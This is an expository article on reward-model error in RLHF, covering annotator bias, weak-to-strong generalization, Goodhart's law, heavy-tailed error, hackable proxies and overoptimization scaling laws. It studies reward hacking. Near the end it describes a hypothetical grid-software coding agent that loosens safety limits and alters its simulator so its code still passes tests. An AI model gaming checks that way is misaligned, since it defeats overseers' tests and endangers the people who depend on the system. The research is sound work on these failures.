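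| 1 | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% | 76% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 13 | 99% | 6% | 81% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 80% |

Pooling raises accuracy from the average annotator's 70% to a peak of about 81% at 13 votes. With more votes, accuracy slips back towards 80%, because few errors remain on the ordinary pairs while extra votes keep making the wrong answer more certain on the biased ones.

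Agreement rates would not reveal the shared bias. Two of these annotators would agree on 66% of pairs, which is within the range found in real datasets. Annotators with no shared bias, each right 78% of the time on every pair, would agree just as often, yet pooling their labels could raise their accuracy to 100%. Testing the judge on new labels from the same annotators would not reveal the bias either. A judge that always predicts the majority's choice would match individual annotators on 80% of ordinary pairs and 70% of biased pairs, and would look reasonably good on both.

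Optimisation makes the problem worse than the 80% figure suggests, because the policy's answers do not keep to the mix of pairs that annotators saw. A 70–30 vote for the worse response produces a reward gap of 0.85 in its favour. Suppose the policy can gain 0.85 on any answer by adding the feature that attracted those votes, and that 1% of the reference policy's answers already have it. The exponentially tilted policy uses the feature in about 2% of answers at a KL coefficient of 1, but in 98% at a coefficient of 0.1, even though the bias affected only a fifth of the comparisons.

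Measurements of annotators' accuracy rarely separate shared errors from independent ones. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time, and a group of AI annotators about 64%. Pooling judgments could improve a 70% rate a great deal if the errors are mostly independent, or hardly at all if they are mostly shared.

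Yan and colleagues also showed that a judge can be flawed even when the annotators make no errors. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, a perfect annotator compared the right response to each prompt with two random wrong ones. Both the judge and the policy trained against it were still far from optimal. For each prompt, the judge's training data left out five of the seven wrong responses.

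Only evidence from outside the group can correct an error that the whole group makes. For example, running code can reveal a bug that every reader missed. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training with less human supervision, warns that rewards become more vulnerable to correlated errors as they depend less on independent evidence. Some of the methods it covers reward a model for agreeing with its own other answers to the same question. This is a majority vote among answers from the same model, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

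### Harsh and lenient raters

Some errors belong to individual annotators but are not random. A harsh rater gives low scores to everything, and a cautious one avoids both ends of the scale. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (2026), Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply a method from educational testing that estimates these habits and removes them. For a rater choosing between adjacent scores k−1 and k, it assumes

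log(P(k) / P(k−1)) = quality of the response − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − the rater's threshold for score k

Raters have to score enough of the same responses for the model to distinguish a harsh rater from a bad batch of responses. If two people rate the same summaries and one consistently scores them lower, the model attributes the difference to that rater's harshness and adjusts their other scores.

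The researchers applied this correction to 6,312 ratings from Stiennon and colleagues' project, in which 15 raters scored summaries of news articles on four criteria. Three raters were consistently lenient. Three others were mostly severe, and one of those three also tended to give scores near the middle of the scale. Before the correction, T5, a model trained on news summaries, had the highest average score among the trained models. After it, two models trained with human feedback on Reddit posts ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

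The new ranking is tentative, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call it a proof of concept. They could not estimate one model covering all the sources of summaries, so they fitted each source separately, which makes the results harder to put on a common scale. Still, their work shows that whether models appear to beat human writers can depend on who rated the summaries.

Pairwise comparisons avoid differences in severity, because a harsh annotator marks down both responses and the gap between them stays the same. Neither approach removes a bias that all the annotators share. The correction measures each annotator's severity relative to the others, so if all 15 overrate fluent summaries that contain invented facts, those summaries will still score better after the correction.

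### Weak supervisors and stronger models

A strong model might also avoid its annotators' errors because it already learned a good deal about the task in pre-training, so the labels would only need to show it which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model in place of the human annotators.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" describes training a small model on correct labels, using it to label new examples, and then training a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, another copy of the larger model was trained on correct labels. The paper's main measure is the performance gap recovered. If the small model scores 60%, the comparison copy scores 80% and the copy trained on the small model's labels scores 70%, the large model has recovered half of the gap.

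The large models nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, the largest ones often recovered more than half of the gap. When the task was to predict which response annotators preferred, using the data behind ChatGPT's reward models, the large models usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. First training the large model on the text of the responses, without the preference labels, added 10 to 20 percentage points. The team did not find out why preferences were harder than the other tasks.

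This test used human preferences as the correct labels, so it could not show a model exceeding the annotators. It showed that the large model predicted their preferences more accurately than the small model did. Burns and colleagues measured only how accurately the resulting reward models predicted preferences, and did not train a policy against those models.

In experiments directly relevant to the worked example, they held the accuracy of the labels on a set of science questions constant and changed only which labels were wrong. The student did much better than its supervisor when the errors were random, but hardly better when they followed a pattern it could easily learn. When the team added random errors on top of a learnable pattern, the student learned the pattern but not the random errors, so its accuracy ended up close to the supervisor's before the random errors were added.

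Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but the researchers warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may predict human errors easily, whereas they get little training in predicting a smaller model's errors.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives a theoretical account for regression, where the model predicts a number:

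student's true error ≤ supervisor's true error − student's disagreement with the supervisor's labels

A student that reproduces every label gains nothing, but one that cannot fit some of the labels, because they don't match what it learned in pre-training, improves on them by at least the size of the misfit. This theorem applies to a particular setting. Disagreement doesn't help in general, since a student can also disagree with labels that are right.

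Choosing which labels to trust can also help. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a model with 125 million parameters labelled pairs from HH-RLHF for a model about ten times its size. The larger model scored 67.7% on a measure based on a gold reward when it trained only on the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about. It scored 65.9% with all of the small model's labels and 64.4% with the human labels. This may be because a small model fitted to many human labels averages out some of their random errors. But the gold reward could also favour the same kinds of response as the small model, in which case the gain would partly reflect a shared bias.

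Gains on one dataset may not carry over to another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion (the supervisors). One student beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on new pairs from the harmlessness dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.5 points on another harmlessness dataset. To address this, they penalised students for moving their internal representations away from those of the pre-trained model. This method was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student trained this way was still 2.6 points less accurate than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

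*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two of the team spent seven days tuning existing methods on chat preferences and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents working in parallel then recovered 97% within five days. Several of the agents' methods compare the weak labels with the strong model's own predictions to find which labels are likely to be wrong.

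The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, so part of the 97% may reflect overfitting to that test. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. The strong model's own preferences on those pairs were too weak to correct the labels. The team suspects that a better way of asking the model would have helped, but for now the evidence that a strong model can overcome weak preference labels comes mostly from small models and public datasets.

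### What the labels are for

All of these experiments assume there is a right answer that annotators can miss. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether there is one depends on what the labels are for. Annotators may extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time to label, provide evidence about some fact, or have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the model should behave.

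If annotators stand in for the developers, the standard is what the developers would have chosen. Developers can overrule any label they disagree with, and can test annotators on pairs the developers have already labelled. A policy exceeds its annotators if it matches the developers' choices more closely than the annotators do, but it can't exceed the developers. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, a majority vote of three annotators matched the developers' choices more closely than a single annotator did.

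If labels are evidence about a fact, such as whether a medical answer is correct, a model exceeds the annotators by being correct more often than they are, and pooling their labels makes sense for the reasons Condorcet gave. Labels can also be evidence about what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive. A judge trained on many annotators may estimate this better than any one of them could. But the split in the vote is part of the answer, so a developer who keeps only the majority's choice loses information.

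If annotators have authority, their decision is the standard, so a policy that departs from it has failed to follow it rather than improved on it. Coyne thinks annotators can have this authority only as a random or representative group, and probably only if the developers agree to be bound by the result. Stiennon and colleagues kept annotators partly for how well they agreed with the researchers, which is a sensible way to extend the researchers' judgement but a poor way to choose representatives.

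The ceiling in the worked example therefore exists only for some questions. A 70% majority that prefers the wrong dose of a drug is mistaken, but there is no error to correct if a representative group with the authority to decide prefers, by the same margin, that a model decline to give opinions on elections. A developer who asks only which response is better overall gets both kinds of judgement in a single label. Coyne recommends asking about them separately, which would let developers check factual claims against outside evidence without overruling annotators on matters that are theirs to decide.

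## How selection magnifies the judge's errors

Even if annotators report exactly what people want, the judge can still make errors, and errors that are small on ordinary answers can do great damage in training. Optimisation favours high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it. Whether true quality keeps rising under stronger optimisation depends on how large the biggest errors are and whether they tend to fall on bad answers.

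### Independent noise

Let X be the true quality of a random response from the reference policy and Z the judge's error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. Assume that X and Z are independent and that both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. A response with proxy reward p then has an expected true quality of k·p, where

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

To derive this, let D = X − k(X + Z) be the remainder. Its covariance with the proxy reward is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero for this choice of k. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every proxy reward, and the expected quality at proxy reward p is k·p. Best-of-n selects using only the proxy reward, so the selected response's average true quality is k times its average proxy reward.

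If quality and error have equal variances, k is 1/2. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The best of 64 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response has an average proxy reward of 2.34 × 1.41 = 3.31 and an average true quality of half that, 1.66. The table gives the same calculation for other values of n:

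| n | Proxy reward | True quality | True quality with a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 6.04 | 3.02 | 4.27 |

The judge's score overstates the improvement by a growing amount, but each extra unit of that score still adds half a unit of true quality, however many samples the developer draws, so true quality never falls. The gains shrink as the number of samples grows. Going from 4 samples to 64 adds 0.93 to true quality, while going from 64 to 1,000, also about a sixteenfold increase, adds only 0.63.

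Gao and colleagues show that nearly the same formula holds for non-normal noise that stays within a narrow range. In their experiments, however, gold reward eventually fell as proxy reward rose. They concluded that either the noise had some other distribution or something besides noise contributed to the fall.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of error the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning corrects for it. Multiplying each score by k gives the response's expected quality, but if k is the same for every response, the ranking doesn't change. The correction changes the choice only when the judge is more reliable about some responses than others. Suppose an unusual response scores 3 with an error variance of 1, and an ordinary one scores 2 with an error variance of 0.1. Their expected qualities are 1.5 and 1.82, so the lower-scoring response is the better choice. A standard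 reward model outputs a score without an error variance, so a policy trained on it learns to give the unusual response.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that can produce this result. All four can affect a preference judge:

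| Kind | Why the proxy fails | Example with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for noise | The best of 64 answers owes half of its score to error |
| Extremal | Selection reaches cases where the usual relationship between proxy and goal breaks down | Longer answers are better within the range annotators saw, and the policy goes far beyond it |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one does not change the other | Thorough answers tend to be long, so the policy pads thin ones |
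| Adversarial | Someone with different goals takes advantage of the proxy | A company tunes its model to the known tastes of the LLM judge behind a public leaderboard |

Length appears twice because it can mislead a judge in two ways. Padding fails at any length because it makes an answer longer without adding the content that made long answers good. Extremal failure can happen without padding, since an answer can be too long even when all of its material is useful.

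Suppose the true value of an answer that is L hundred words long is 4L − L²/2, and annotators compared answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, worth 3.5, 6 and 7.5. A judge that fits a straight line to these values learns 1.67 + 2L. It is never wrong by more than about 0.33 on the lengths it has seen, and it ranks every pair correctly. Beyond them, the two diverge:

| Length in words | Judge's score | True value |
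|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 400 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 600 | 13.7 | 6.0 |
| 800 | 17.7 | 0.0 |

A policy trained against this judge improves until its answers reach 400 words and then gets worse, while its score keeps rising at the same rate. Testing the judge on more answers of 100 to 300 words would not expose the problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call "model insufficiency". The learned relationship is too simple, but what it leaves out matters little until selection moves answers far enough outside that range.

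They describe a second form of extremal failure, a change of regime, in which a correctly learned relationship stops applying beyond some boundary. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than those it was built for. A reward model that truncates long inputs would have a similar boundary, since nothing after the cut-off can affect the score. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to foresee because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

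The adversarial kind requires an agent with its own goals, which a policy in training may not have. But Manheim and Garrabrant include a case that closely resembles reward training. In a story about colonial India, British officials paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The number of dead cobras was a fair measure of progress only until people started breeding them. Similarly, a policy can change features of its answers that hardly varied in the annotators' data. Each update makes whatever scored well more likely, so this can happen without any intent to deceive.

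### Heavy-tailed error

Noise that is independent of quality can also cause a decline if very large errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so an error of ten standard deviations practically never happens. If errors are heavy-tailed and the chance of one above t is 1/t³, one response in a thousand has an error above 10 and one in a billion has an error above 1,000.

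Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. Their construction takes the responses with errors above some very large t and raises their combined probability to c/t. These responses add at least c to the average reward, at a cost in KL divergence of roughly

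(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(error > t) )

With the 1/t³ tail, a model can raise the average error by 10 if 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.16 nats. With errors above one million, it needs only one such answer in 100,000, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The divergence doesn't shrink this way when errors are normal, because the logarithm then grows like t²/2 and outweighs the factor of 1/t. Raising the average of a standard normal error by 10 requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

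A policy can match the reference policy except for one freak response in every 100,000 answers. If true quality is light-tailed, the policy's average quality will hardly change, but its average proxy reward can be arbitrarily high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and even a very strict KL limit does not rule it out.

They found a similar result for a developer who accepts only responses scoring above a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of accepted responses returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This is because a moderately high score suggests a good response with some luck, while an extremely high score is most likely the result of one very large error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a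 similar result for power-law errors with a heavier tail than quality, finding that the proxy and quality are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

Kwa and colleagues proved that if error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. It is therefore important to test whether a real judge's errors have heavy tails.

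They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The true errors are unknown, so they looked at the distribution of the rewards, which would usually be heavy-tailed if the errors were. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's on the Llama texts, but Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

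Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so the team also searched for high-scoring strings with a method other researchers had developed for attacking chatbots. The best string they found was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would produce a divergence of 13.35 nats, while raising the average reward by only about 0.02. Ordinary selection gains far more reward for the same divergence.

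The evidence therefore suggests light tails, but it comes from two fairly small models, and the search had more than 10^2000 possible strings to choose from. Even if the tails were heavy, training might not find the rare responses with extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-divergence policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that a judge with bounded scores rules them out. But when true value is itself heavy-tailed, as with trading profits, capping scores removes the incentive to pursue very large gains and avoid very large losses.

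### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models have light-tailed errors, something other than heavy tails must explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

Stronger selection can lower quality even when the judge's errors have light tails and the judge is unbiased at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The judge scores responses with a quality above 1 or below −1 perfectly, but adds a normal error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 to the mediocre responses in between. Responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74. The average falls to 0.57 for scores above 2 and to 0.32 for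 scores above 4, where a perfect judge would have selected responses averaging 4.2. Excellent responses are so rare that, among responses scoring above 4, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber them by more than 500 to one.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which the policy can make only three responses to a prompt. Each has a true acceptability, the chance that it is acceptable, and a spurious feature that annotators' data happened to reward. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times the spurious feature:

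| Response | Frequency under the reference policy | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This judge looks excellent on the reference policy's responses. Its scores correlate at 0.88 with true acceptability, and when two sampled responses differ, it ranks them correctly 92% of the time. Its only mistake is that it scores the rare hack highest, slightly above the good response and well above the fair one.

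As the KL coefficient β falls, the exponentially tilted policy, which reweights each response by exp(reward/β), changes as follows:

| β | Good | Fair | Hack | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.002 | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
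| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.3 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 3.9 | 0.640 | 0.401 |

At first, optimisation mainly replaces fair responses with good ones, because their rewards differ by 0.14, while those of good responses and hacks differ by only 0.02. Once the fair responses are gone, the reward can rise only by replacing good responses with hacks. True acceptability peaks at about 0.86 and falls below that of the untrained policy when β drops under about 0.008. As the proxy reward rises by its last 0.02, true acceptability falls by 0.46.

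A developer watching the score would see nothing alarming. It rises throughout, and the slowdown after β = 0.03 looks like ordinary convergence.

The harm in this example comes from the spurious feature being strongest in the least acceptable response, not from heavy tails, since every number lies between 0 and 1. Gans derives a general formula that multiplies the tilt towards acceptable responses by an extra factor, the average of exp(0.4 × spurious feature/β) among responses of a given acceptability. If the feature were independent of acceptability, this factor would be the same at every level of acceptability and would cancel, so optimisation could only raise acceptability.

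In practice, the judge's errors are unlikely to be independent of an answer's quality. Flattery and padding leave less room for substance, so features that inflate the judge's score often reduce quality.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually assess a judge by its average accuracy on held-out comparisons. What they need to know is the regret of the policy it produces, meaning how far that policy's true quality falls short of the best available policy's. Let ε be the judge's average absolute error on the distribution of its training data. If the developer picks the policy with the highest proxy reward, then

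regret ≤ (C + C*) · ε

Here C is the largest factor by which the chosen policy makes any response more common than it was in the training data, and C* is the same factor for the best policy. Because the chosen policy's proxy reward is at least as high as the best policy's, its true quality falls short of the best policy's by at most the amount the judge overrates the chosen policy plus the amount it underrates the best one. Each amount is at most the judge's average error on that policy's own responses, which is at most Cε for the chosen policy and C*ε for the best one.

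A small enough ε guarantees low regret if C and C* are limited, but they can be enormous. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it overrates one kind of response by 5 points, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 of the training responses. The judge's average error on the training responses is 0.0005, which almost any test would miss. A policy that gives only this kind of response has a C of 10,000, and the judge overrates it by the full 5 points. If a policy gives a response that never occurs in the training data, C has no limit, and the average error doesn't include the judge's error on that response.

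In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues show that a low error on the training data does not guarantee a good optimised policy. A KL limit reduces this danger less than one might expect. If the training data came from the reference policy, a policy that gives the overrated kind of response half the time is only 3.9 nats away from that reference. By the usual formula, best-of-n moves further than this at n = 1,000.

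A successful training run does not prove that a judge is sound. McKinney, Duan and colleagues point out in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that earlier work mostly tested a learned reward on the policy trained alongside it. They studied cases in which such a reward failed to train a new policy from scratch. A plausible reason is that the labels collected during the first run cover the first policy's behaviour, while a new policy may, as it learns, behave in ways that nobody labelled.

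### Why unhackable proxies are rare

An imperfect judge would be safe to optimise if raising its score could never lower true quality. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call such a judge an unhackable proxy. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies one way and the true reward ranks them the other way.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that if the policy can be any probability distribution over actions, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. A judge can rank every individual response correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose three responses are truly worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and the judge scores them 0, 0.6 and 1. Compare a policy that always gives the middle response with one that gives the best response 55% of the time and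 the worst 45% of the time. The judge gives the first policy the higher average, 0.6 to 0.55, but the second has the higher true average, 0.55 to 0.5.

The general proof uses the same kind of mixture. Suppose the two rewards agree on the best and worst policies. Any other policy then has the same true reward as some mixture of those two, and the same proxy reward as some mixture of them, possibly a different one. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy on one reward and worse on the other. The proxy can be unhackable only if the two mixtures are the same for every policy, so the two rewards must rank all policies alike. In the case of single responses to a prompt, the judge's scores must then equal the true values apart from a change of zero point and unit.

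Skalse and colleagues also looked at two narrower sets of policies: those that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, and those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. They got the same result, because probabilities can still vary continuously in every direction within either set.

If the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but it is easy to choose a hackable one instead. In one of the paper's examples, a robot decides which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms are equally valuable, a reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, since it never ranks two choices in the wrong order. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward that counts them equally is unhackable. If the third room is worth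 3 instead, the same reward wrongly ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone. A language model's probabilities vary continuously, so its set of policies is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

A hackable proxy may still work well. In the example with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1, a policy that maximises the judge's score gives the best response every time. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts a policy with a low score and high true value as evidence against the proxy, even if training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They acknowledge that the definition may be too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They recommend training a policy on a learned reward in a controlled setting and checking it before deployment.

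*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) gives a less strict definition. A proxy that is correlated with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the judge with scores of 0, 0.6 and 1 is safe provided its scores are correlated with true value under the reference policy, as they are for any sensible mix of the three responses. Gans's judge is hackable, because maximising its score lowers acceptability from 0.743 to 0.4. This definition is closer to what a developer cares about, but it covers only the end point of optimisation, so it does not show how far it is safe to optimise.

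### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They consider objectives that score outcomes, whatever actions led to them. They define a catastrophe as any result below a threshold between two baselines. The first is the result of a policy chosen without any information. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network mostly falls over and does little harm. The second is the result of a highly capable agent maximising an arbitrary objective, which is likely to be far worse because the agent can rearrange the world to suit that objective.

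In the simplest version of their model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a fraction s of all outcomes are safe. Only a random fraction a of outcomes turn out to be attainable, and the designer does not know in advance which ones. If the agent is to reach a safe outcome with probability at least v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · KL(v ‖ s)

bits of information about the true reward. Here KL(v ‖ s) is the divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities v and s, measured in bits. It is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor 1/a arises because the designer must prepare for every possible set of attainable outcomes. The proof divides outcomes at random into 1/a groups, only one of which will be attainable. The proxy's favourite in each group must usually be safe, and what the designer learns about one group is no help with the next.

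Suppose one outcome in a million is safe, one in a billion is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result 99% of the time. Identifying a safe outcome takes about 20 bits, so the proxy needs about 20 billion bits. An annotator's choice between two responses supplies at most one bit, so a designer relying only on comparisons would need at least 20 billion of them.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation within a cluster and none between clusters. The bound hardly changes if similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But a judge built on a pre-trained language model can generalise much more broadly, and it already contains a great deal of information about what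 people value, learned from human writing. That information counts towards the total, so the bound doesn't show that real judges contain too little information.

The argument also applies more naturally to agents that act in the world than to a chatbot whose answers a judge reads one at a time. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. A developer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but could not list every such trick in advance. A less capable agent would be safer because it would struggle even to get a code change accepted.

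The earlier results concern how wrong a judge is. Here the danger from a given judge also depends on how capable the agent optimising against it is, so the same objective can be harmless for one model and disastrous for a later one.

Marklund and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that budget improves on the best uninformed policy when a KL penalty limits optimisation by the right amount. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. In Gans's example the right amount is easy to find because the true acceptabilities are known. The theorem proves only that a suitable proxy and penalty exist, so a developer with a real judge has to measure true quality separately to find the turning point.

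## Measured rise and fall of true quality

Finding the turning point with human labels would take a great many comparisons. To tell a 58% win rate from a 60% one with reasonable confidence, a developer needs about 4,800 comparisons for each policy, and a full curve takes many policies. Gao and colleagues used a gold model instead of human labels, which let them trace the curve for many judges.

### The gold-model experiment

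Most runs started from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on the InstructGPT contractors' answers. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The team kept 10% of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Two smaller judges did little better than chance, so the team left them out.

They then optimised the policy against each judge, using best-of-n in some runs and PPO in others, and recorded both rewards throughout. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that studied it. To make judges comparable, the team set the starting policy's average reward to zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

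Gold reward rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept climbing. One prompt in the best-of-n runs was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a 12-million-parameter judge scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. Among 100, it scored a muddled description of a tornado highest, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

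### Two formulas for the curve

The team wrote gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. Two formulas fitted the data:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and judge. In both formulas, α sets how fast gold reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.

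Gold reward peaks where its slope with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where gold reward equals α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where gold reward equals β·d.

Take α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values chosen only for illustration. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 samples:

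| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 0.79 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so a developer loses little by drawing either 64 or 1,000 samples. But drawing 60,000 gives an answer hardly better than drawing 4. A better judge, with β = 0.1, would raise the peak to 1.6 and move it to 16 nats. Best-of-n would need about 24 million samples per prompt to reach that peak, so developers using it with a good enough judge would never see the decline.

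The reinforcement-learning peak is much more sensitive to the judge than the best-of-n peak because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.5 after about 55 nats. If β falls by a quarter, to 0.15, the peak doubles to 3.0 and occurs at about 400 nats. Gold reward also declines more gently after the peak than it does with best-of-n. If the formulas hold that far, best-of-n loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches 4 times its value at the peak, while reinforcement learning loses its gain at 7.4 times.

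The team found both formulas by trial and error, so the fit alone is weak evidence for them. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it accurately predicted the results when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of each run and checked it against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

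Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a theoretical reason for the square root. Suppose quality under the starting policy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. For any policy at divergence K and any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

t × (gain in average quality) ≤ K + t²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K), which makes the bound tightest, gives a gain of at most √(2K), or 1.41·d. Even with a perfect judge, the gain can't exceed this straight line in d. The reinforcement-learning formula must therefore fail close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues knew about the infinite slope, but a version of the formula without it made worse predictions at large distances.

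"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the constants α and β in terms of Goodhart's law. Independent noise in the judge makes true quality rise less steeply, but still in a straight line. For example, if the judge's errors vary as much as true quality does, the best possible slope drops from 1.41 to 1. The paper therefore attributes the gap between the slope of the proxy reward and α to regressional error, and β mostly to extremal error, in which the policy reaches responses unlike those the judge learned from. This reading is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it separately.

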